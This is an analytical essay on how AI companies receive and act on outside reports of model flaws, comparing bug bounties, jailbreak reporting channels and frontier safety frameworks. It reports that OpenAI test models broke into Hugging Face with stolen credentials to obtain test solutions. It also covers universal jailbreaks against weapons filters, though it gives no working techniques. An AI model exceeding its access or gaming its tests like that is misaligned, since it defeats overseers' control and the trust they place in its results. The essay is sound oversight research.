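Anthropic interpreted vulnerability reporting as AI developers telling each other about risks. Its three-paragraph statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers could share significant risks they discovered and ways to reduce them. Anthropic said it was piloting such a process with other AI labs. It also committed to experimenting with disclosure processes and sharing what it learned with governments and other labs, because nobody yet knew what good practice looked like.

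This is close to the UK government's advice on sharing information, and it deals with a problem that Inflection's policy barely addresses. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a developer that hears of it should warn the others. But the UK government had asked for a way for outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic wrote that it might discuss jailbreaks with competitors, but it offered no bounty, safe harbour or contact for outsiders who wanted to report one.

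Google could point to the most action on its promise. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, answered the UK government, and Google itself ran the bounty. Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* describes two steps. In August 2023, Google joined the White House and other companies in an event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where thousands of outside researchers could look for flaws in AI systems. It then expanded its existing bounty to cover generative AI and published guidelines on what was in scope.

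Google's guidelines were much more detailed than Inflection's single example. They listed kinds of attack and marked particular scenarios as in or out of scope. For instance, copying a model's structure and weights imprecisely was out of scope, as was copying a model that wasn't confidential. Google would not pay for a problem it already knew about. Researchers could still report an AI flaw missing from the list if it met the programme's general conditions.

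Google later published results as well, which Inflection never did. In the first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate for Google's bounty programme as a whole. This is some evidence that a company can run a public bounty for AI products without being overwhelmed by useless reports. It is weaker evidence about a bounty like the one Inflection described, because Google excluded jailbreaks.

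OpenAI had less to do because it had opened a public bounty in April 2023, three months before the pledge. It invited the public to report security flaws in its systems through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounty programmes. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards through new bug bounty*. Under the terms as they stood in July 2024, OpenAI did not pay for reports of problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and asked people to submit them on a separate web form instead of through Bugcrowd. Its safe harbour did cover research on model behaviour that followed the programme's rules, and OpenAI said it might occasionally reward academic work on model safety.

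OpenAI told everyone where to report model flaws and offered some legal protection, but would not normally pay for reports. Inflection offered bounties for model flaws, but only to people it had chosen. OpenAI's arrangement was more useful to the student with a jailbreak because she could report it the same day.

The written answers were poor predictors of what the companies would do. Anthropic's answer did not mention outside researchers, but the company later invited them to look for universal jailbreaks (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*), and by February 2025 it had a public disclosure policy for technical flaws. Inflection gave a more relevant answer and already had a programme running, but nothing visible came of it. The most likely reason is that Anthropic kept building frontier models and had growing safety problems to solve, while Inflection lost most of the people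 who could have run a bounty. After a change like that, a promise on a company's website lapses unless someone inside the company, or a regulator, has a reason to see that it is kept.

### The rapid review of the 2023 policies

Within days of the companies' answers, 15 researchers compared them with the UK government's paper. The group included specialists in AI alignment, regulation, forecasting and language model security. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge hosts their review, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues).

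The reviewers divided the government's paper into 42 practices. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might meet and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The reviewers then converted the totals into percentages and letter grades. An A required at least 90%, and anything below 50% was an F.

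| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Little on auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy on responsible scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Thin on reporting about its models |
| Meta | 48% | F | Weak on securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

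Inflection has no score because the reviewers scored only the six companies that released their policies on 27 October, the day the government published its paper.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. This wording is slightly loose, because the percentages are shares of the available points, and a company that "maybe" met every practice would score 50% without clearly meeting any. The reviewers also treated the list as practices that companies should be following, whereas the government had offered a menu and let companies choose from it. Amazon's 58% therefore shows that its policy covered less of the menu than Anthropic's, but it does not show that Amazon broke a promise.

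The total scores are almost no help in judging companies on vulnerability reporting. Only three of the 42 practices concern it, and together they are worth six of the 84 points, so a company that ignored outside reports completely could still have scored 93% and received an A. The reviewers' public spreadsheet has a score for every practice, but their discussion does not mention vulnerability reporting as a strength or a weakness of any of the six companies.

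Anthropic, for example, came first overall, but its vulnerability answer alone would have earned it little credit for a process open to outsiders or for a public reporting channel. Most of its credit would have come from its plans to share information. Inflection would probably have done no worse on the same three practices. It could have claimed one or two points for its pilot, none for a public channel, and perhaps one for its work towards common standards.

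The reviewers found that none of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, a weakness that bears on what happens after a report arrives. They also noticed that all six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and suggested that the government had written it too vaguely. The practice of establishing a vulnerability management process is arguably too vague as well, since almost any company with a bug bounty could claim to have done it, whether or not it accepts reports about the behaviour of its models.

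## What the later frameworks say about reports from outside

In 2023 a company could run a bug bounty without connecting it to any decision about its models. Frontier safety frameworks made a connection possible, because most of them make the release of a dangerous model depend on particular safeguards. If a company released a model only because a filter stops it from helping with biological weapons, a researcher who gets past the filter gives the company a reason to reconsider the release. The wording of the company's framework determines whether it has to act on that reason.

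### How a capability threshold works

A framework starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might use a chatbot to make a biological weapon without the experts he would otherwise need. The company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a realistic danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

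Staff test the model for that ability, typically before release and during training. They try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would make it look safer than it is. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on requests, limits on who gets access and better protection against theft of the weights. Its leaders then judge whether the safeguards are good enough and decide whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it.

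Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal version as an if-then rule with two measurements. A key risk indicator, R, measures how dangerous the model's abilities are. A key control indicator, C, measures how well the safeguards work. With r as the threshold and c as the required level of protection, the rule is:

If R ≥ r, then C ≥ c.

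If the company cannot raise C to c, it should pause. As an invented example, r might be a score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and c might be a filter that stops 99 out of 100 attempts by skilled testers. Real frameworks are rarely this exact. Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

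Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of danger until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI announced its first Critical model, Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. It believes that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities largely on its own and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems. A report that someone had got round Astra's cyber safeguards could therefore be relevant to OpenAI's development work as well as to the public release.

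### Where an outsider's report could enter

A universal jailbreak is evidence that C is lower than the company thought. The company approved the release based on its old estimate, so it ought to review that decision.

A researcher might also show that the company has underestimated R. With better prompting, she might get the model to complete a laboratory task that it had failed in the company's own tests, in which case it may need safeguards it never had. Or she might describe a danger that the company doesn't track at all. The company would probably have no process for handling that report. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

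A single jailbreak rarely shows that a company's safeguards are inadequate, because no filter stops everything. The company has to find out how many harmful requests the technique works on, how much skill it takes and whether the answers are useful. A company that took outside reports seriously would state in its framework who makes that judgement, how soon, and what happens to the model in the meantime. *Deployment corrections* (2023) already explored contingency plans for cases where a company's precautions before release prove inadequate.

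The choice of baseline also affects which reports matter. According to METR, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. If a jailbreak produces weapons advice that a rival's unguarded chatbot gives freely, the advice would still count towards both companies' thresholds, because the rival's chatbot isn't part of the comparison. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, by contrast, uses existing tools as its baseline. A company could, without contradiction, use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, so a low bounty score doesn't necessarily mean that a finding is irrelevant to the framework.

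Companies can also change or remove their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. An outsider who had shown this in July would have had a strong case under the draft, but a much weaker one under the final version.

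### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

| Point | Standing in version 3.4, July 2026 | What the policy provides |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | Commits, loosely | Bounties are among the protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve, though specifics may change |
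| Reports from uninvited outsiders | Silent | No channel or procedure |
| Time to respond to them | Silent | No deadline |
| Reassessment after a safeguard fails | Mentions | Regular public reports must discuss how well safeguards work and how they have changed |
| Outside review | Commits, in limited cases | At least one reviewer when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions |

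Under the first threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and lists "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence" as ways to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks. It promises measures of equal or greater strength over time, so it could replace the bounties with something it judged equally strong. A footnote describes this column of the policy as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Even so, the policy gives outside findings a recognised purpose in maintaining a particular safeguard, which Inflection's 2023 policy did not.

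Anthropic's employees have a much clearer route. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It makes none of these promises to outsiders who raise the same concern. The procedure covers breaches of the policy rather than flaws in a model, so it would not fully suit jailbreak reports, but it shows that Anthropic can write a detailed reporting commitment.

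Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the company's disclosure policy and bounties among the channels for outside reports. The scaling policy does not require staff who handle these reports to pass serious ones to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy and approves releases. Staff may well do so anyway, but that depends on internal practice.

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the dangers included in the version in force in 2025. A technique that gets Claude to write an exploit can therefore matter a great deal to Anthropic's bounty staff even if it defeats no safeguard that the thresholds require.

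### The 2026 revisions to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Proof that a safeguard had failed would have borne directly on whether the company was meeting that condition. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it replaced the condition and dropped the pledge to pause. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

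One recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their restrictions are hard to jailbreak reliably. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it. If a universal jailbreak weakened that argument, Anthropic would now have a reason to reconsider its position, but it would not be breaching a condition for release.

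Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe Anthropic's safeguards, discuss how effective they are, and disclose noteworthy departures from what the previous report described. This is the closest the policy comes to requiring reassessment. Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A failed safeguard on an existing model does not trigger such an analysis.

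Later revisions have mostly strengthened outside review. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, and allows several reviewers to divide a report as long as at least one of them sees each part. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

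One such reviewer, METR, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This is an outside report about R, made with access to private data that no bounty participant would have. Anthropic chose to grant that access, so the arrangement doesn't help someone who reports a finding uninvited.

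The rule for when Anthropic must have a review is also less clear than it looks. It applies if Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. But because the rule depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, it might not apply when the company as a whole has crossed it.

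Anthropic has also changed what it needs from its bounty. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October it announced that an automated system had met this goal. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

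If the result holds up, it is good for safety, since Anthropic can find many jailbreaks before an attacker does, but it is not a good reason to stop listening to outsiders. Anthropic judged its own contest and had not yet published a detailed account. The eight questions also tested only whether someone could get past a known filter on a known subject. They could not show whether the machine would find a danger nobody had thought to ask about, or an unprotected route to the model, and an outsider's perspective is most useful for finding these.

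### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its *Preparedness Framework* to its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

The newer framework, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, offers outsiders more. One section covers critical safety incidents, from detection and triage through investigation to external reporting, and another covers input from external experts. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI may learn of potential incidents through automated monitoring, staff or feedback from end users. An ordinary user's report can therefore, in principle, enter OpenAI's safety process. But the procedure is for incidents, and it is unclear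 whether staff would apply it to a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to obtain test solutions from a production database, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring.

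On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI had already made mandatory for its most capable training runs. Classifiers check every token (a small unit of text), and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing the runs need. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

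These changes all concern how OpenAI monitors its own models, which makes sense given what went wrong. None of the announced measures sets a deadline for handling a warning from outside the company. Yet OpenAI had underestimated a model's abilities and chosen its precautions accordingly, a kind of mistake that outside evidence can correct. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release and includes a section on incident response and disclosure, but is not a new version of the framework.

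### The other ten frameworks

METR's December 2025 comparison shows how far each company had committed to stopping when safeguards are inadequate. An outsider's report of a failed safeguard has little force if the company never promised to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards. In the table, "commits" means METR recorded a commitment, "mentions" means it recorded only an intention, and "silent" means it found neither. The Anthropic row reflects version 3.4 of its framework, a later version.

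| Developer | Version and date | Withholding a model | Halting development | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Commits only in certain competitive situations | Commits only in certain competitive situations | Commits, in limited cases |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Commits | Commits | Mentions |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, as of December 2025 | Commits | Commits | Mentions |
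| Meta | As of December 2025 | Commits | Commits | Mentions |
| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Commits | Commits | Mentions |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Commits | Silent | Mentions |
| xAI | August 2025 | Commits | Silent | Mentions |
| NVIDIA | As of December 2025 | Silent | Commits | Mentions |
| Cohere | As of December 2025 | Silent | Silent | Mentions |
| G42 | As of December 2025 | Commits | Commits | Mentions |
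| Naver | As of December 2025 | Commits | Silent | Mentions |
| Magic | As of December 2025 | Silent | Commits | Mentions |

METR did not compare the frameworks on bug bounties, outside reports or response times, so the table cannot show which of the ten companies' frameworks cover them. Any of the companies may also have revised its framework in 2026.

The commitments to withhold a model are weaker for this purpose than they look. METR defines them as promises to stop deployment if a dangerous ability emerges before the company has safeguards ready. A jailbreak usually comes later, when the safeguards are in place and customers depend on the model. A company could sensibly apply the same principle to a safeguard that breaks, but promising not to launch without a working filter doesn't quite commit it to withdrawing the model if the filter later fails.

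Which reports matter under a framework also depends on the dangers it covers. All the companies except Cohere include biological or chemical weapons, so a jailbreak that unlocks help with them is relevant under almost every framework. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment. Microsoft and Amazon include the automation of AI research, and xAI and Naver include loss of control. G42 covers only biological threats and cyberattacks, and Meta covers only those and chemical weapons. If a researcher caught one of Meta's models sabotaging its user's work, the finding would be serious but fall outside the dangers Meta covers.

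Cohere and NVIDIA cover a broader range of harms than the frameworks that concentrate on catastrophe. Cohere includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale. The researcher whose model marked down job applicants with foreign-sounding names would therefore have a better claim under these two frameworks than under the stricter-looking ones. But METR found no capability thresholds in either framework, or in Naver's, so her evidence could not show that a model had crossed one.

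### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

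A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and up to 100% for fuller treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. They looked only at the frameworks, so a company got no credit for a bounty described elsewhere.

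| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
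| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion would have scored 51%, so the companies could improve a great deal just by borrowing from each other.

Several criteria are closely related to outside reporting. No company scored above 10% on using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could happen. A jailbreak report is much the same kind of evidence as a red-team finding, so companies that have not promised to learn systematically from testers they hired are unlikely to have promised to learn from strangers. Safeguards can also weaken as attackers improve, so the researchers looked for commitments to keep checking them after release.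 They found Meta's commitments on monitoring after deployment more detailed than Google DeepMind's, which rely more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

SaferAI's governance scores are relevant to who would hear about a serious report. Only Anthropic documented a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether a company expressed an intention, while SaferAI scored how much detail it gave.

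The low totals are not alarming by themselves, because the researchers chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of experience. Even a high score would show only that a company had written its procedures down, not that the procedures were good. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, not its 2026 rewrite. The study is most useful for showing the gaps that nearly all the companies share.

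### A universal jailbreak under two frameworks

Suppose a company finds that its new model could significantly help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. It releases the model because a filter blocks such requests. An outside researcher then reports one way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter on every harmful question she tries.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model has reached the first threshold, and Anthropic has promised filters at least as robust as its original ones. Staff therefore have to work out whether the jailbreak shows that the filter has fallen below that level. The policy has no test for this, such as a maximum number of questions that a jailbreak may unlock. If the filter falls short, Anthropic must restore the protection or replace it with something equally strong, but the policy sets no deadline. Anthropic should have the means to do this, since its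 May 2025 report on these protections described a range of rapid response options for jailbreaks, each with different trade-offs.

Anthropic does not have to withdraw the model while it works on the problem. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. The public may learn of the problem from the next Risk Report. However, a report published on 1 October may cover events only up to 1 September, and the next might not appear until 1 April. A jailbreak reported to Anthropic on 2 September could therefore stay out of the Risk Reports for almost seven months. Version 3.4 added up to a month of that delay by introducing the gap between the date a report covers and the date it appears.

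Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the model has probably reached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until it had sufficiently minimised the risk. On a literal reading, it met this condition on launch day. A more natural reading is that the condition applies for as long as the model is available, since a novice with a jailbreak is equally dangerous whenever he finds it. On that reading, the jailbreak reopens the deployment decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for the model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

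OpenAI's promise is stronger because it covers the risk itself, which implies that OpenAI should take the model down if the filter can't be fixed. Anthropic's is easier to check because Anthropic names a minimum standard for the filter and must regularly discuss the filter's effectiveness in public. According to Blockport, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. A jailbreak changes neither the model nor its integrations, so finding one would not by itself trigger that requirement. Both companies have thought harder about what to publish when a model becomes more dangerous than when its safeguards turn out to be weaker than they believed.

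The Fable 5 case of June 2026 shows that a framework may have little to do with the outcome of a report. Amazon reported a jailbreak concerning cyberattacks, which are not among the policy's four thresholds, and Anthropic suspended the model after the US government imposed export controls on it.

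## How companies receive, grade and fix reported flaws

The frameworks leave most of the handling of outside reports, from first contact to repair, to the companies' reporting programmes.

### The test of February 2024

A report can fail at the first step if the researcher can't find anyone to send it to. In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, checked how well 16 companies were keeping their promises to the American and British governments about reporting. He reviewed each company's processes for security flaws and for model flaws, submitted test reports to see whether the processes worked, and scored each company out of 20.

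| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, NVIDIA |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 16 | Inflection |
| 14 | Meta |
| 13 | Anthropic |
| 12 | Cohere, OpenAI |
| 9 | Salesforce |
| 6 | Adobe, Amazon |
| 5 | IBM, Palantir |
| 4 | Scale AI |
| 1 | Stability AI |

A company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and answering queries, but twelve of the sixteen scored lower. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies clearly could make an address easy to find when they wanted to.

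Companies were much better at receiving reports about security flaws than reports about model flaws. Jones suggested that the security processes had been used more, or that companies took them more seriously. Companies that used one procedure for both kinds of flaw also did better than those with separate procedures.

Inflection's score of 16 is surprising because its policy gave no public contact for reporting vulnerabilities. But most of the points came from being reachable and replying, which a small company with attentive staff could probably manage without a formal programme. It is hard to tell from the scores whether anyone fixed the flaws.

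The ranking is now out of date. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Inflection's closed pilot may have been an exception, if it was still running. By July 2025 Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks, and the Future of Life Institute found nothing equivalent at the six other developers it compared. OpenAI has since started paying for them in occasional campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit only two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both had middling scores in the 2024 ranking, where Google had full marks.

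### Where to send a report now

Anthropic has the most reporting routes, and researchers have to choose among them. In May 2026 it closed its disclosure programme to new reports and sent everyone to its public bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies (Anthropic, 2026). That bounty takes technical flaws, while cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 go to another HackerOne programme. Universal jailbreaks that unlock information about biological threats go to a third, if Anthropic has admitted the researcher, or to an open web form on the help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Researchers can email Anthropic about any other problem with a model's behaviour, but its disclosure policy and bounty terms give different addresses.

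Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is too strong for biological weapons at Anthropic, whose web form accepts such reports. When Anthropic announced the form in May 2025, it said it would reply within seven days to successful submissions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It did not mention payment. The claim is more accurate for the other developers, and for chemical weapons at Anthropic, where a researcher can only write to general email addresses.

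### Who may join a bounty and what it pays

The programmes that pay the most for jailbreaks are the hardest to enter. The table covers programmes for flaws in AI models and products.

| Programme | Who may take part | How long it is open | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | Ongoing | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Since July 2026 | None |
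| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Ongoing | From $250 |
| OpenAI, biological-risk bounty for GPT-5.5 | Accepted applicants with relevant experience | About three months | $25,000 |
| Google, AI reward programme | Anyone | Ongoing | Up to $20,000 |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted researchers fairly generous terms. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis and gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current filters attached. It also shares the set of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. The top reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the 2025 bounty, which lasted only about a week and tested filters that Anthropic had not yet deployed.

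OpenAI's biological-risk bounty was much narrower. It covered one model in one product, the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI paid the full $25,000 only for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all of the bounty's five questions. The same weakness would not have qualified if found in ChatGPT or after the bounty closed.

Google bases its rewards on the kind of flaw and the importance of the product, so a flaw in Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, its note-taking tool. The $20,000 reward is for the most serious flaws in the most important products. The $30,000 reported by Infosecurity Magazine probably includes bonuses.

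The remaining companies offer little to people who report jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model, and that xAI had no bounty for jailbreaks. Both companies still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026. Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Microsoft's bounty also excluded them in 2024, and argued that such bounties technically met the White House commitment but left out important safety concerns.

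A high maximum payment is also a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. The forum post reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under its Safety Bug Bounty, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the programme presumably began in private. The post's most likely explanation for the low payments and few rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already robust. It also considers two others, that too few people know about the bounty or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

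### From acknowledgement to repair

For technical flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, the longest period that CISA and its partners suggest. It then promises to evaluate the finding promptly, confirm a valid flaw with the researcher, take appropriate steps to fix it "to the extent feasible", and make its best efforts to keep the researcher informed. It sets no deadline for the fix. In its February 2025 disclosure policy, Anthropic also said it would, where applicable, confirm its plan for a fix "within an established timeline". The May 2026 bounty terms omit this commitment, but little is lost because Anthropic never said how long the timeline was.

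Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from these terms. It asks anyone who reports one by email to include enough detail for staff to replicate it, but sets no deadline for its reply.

Triage favours researchers who can demonstrate the flaws they report. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI systems. If two people report the same flaw, it pays the first whose report staff can reproduce, and it pays one bounty for several flaws that share an underlying cause. This last rule can be hard on researchers. In May 2026, Anthropic warned that it was working on a general fix for flaws that let commands run in Claude Code, its coding tool, without the user's permission. It still welcomed reports of such flaws but expected to close many of them as duplicates. A general fix is better engineering than a series of small ones, but a researcher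 who finds a new bypass cannot know in advance whether the planned fix covers it.

OpenAI accepts an exploit that works only some of the time if its impact is high, but the researcher has to show that it was not a fluke. That could mean running the attack dozens of times at her own expense.

The clearest promise to act on a jailbreak came from Anthropic in June 2026. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as its own staff confirm the severity. It is also creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. Few reports will qualify for the most severe class, and for less serious jailbreaks Anthropic says only that it will match its response to the severity.

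Gleave's experience suggests that having good contacts at AI companies doesn't ensure that reported flaws get fixed. He and Barton-Cooper say that the companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

### Trying the channels at Google and xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method in two Google feedback tools. One is the thumbs-down button under an answer, which lets a user label the answer as offensive or unsafe, or report that the model took a harmful action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave received no acknowledgement when they used it and had no way to follow what happened next. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, on which users explain why the answer breaks the law in their country. Google states on the form that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

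In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's official safety address. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one email to one company, and xAI's staff may have fixed the problem without telling him. Still, a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company fixed the flaw or never read the message, and few reports deserve a reply more than this one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal motive for not replying, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but having too few staff to answer reports would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring the message would also be a poor way to avoid a record, since the automated reply shows that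 it arrived.

Both men have a stake in the outcome, and their article argues for an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. Anyone can easily check their account of the buttons and forms, though the account of the email rests on Barton-Cooper's word.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index supports the same conclusion, though less precisely, because it grades bounties only as part of a wider category on risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in that category, which indicates uneven testing and little outside input. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Google DeepMind's grade matches those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks, so the grade evidently depends on much besides bounties.

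### Companies grade their own flaws

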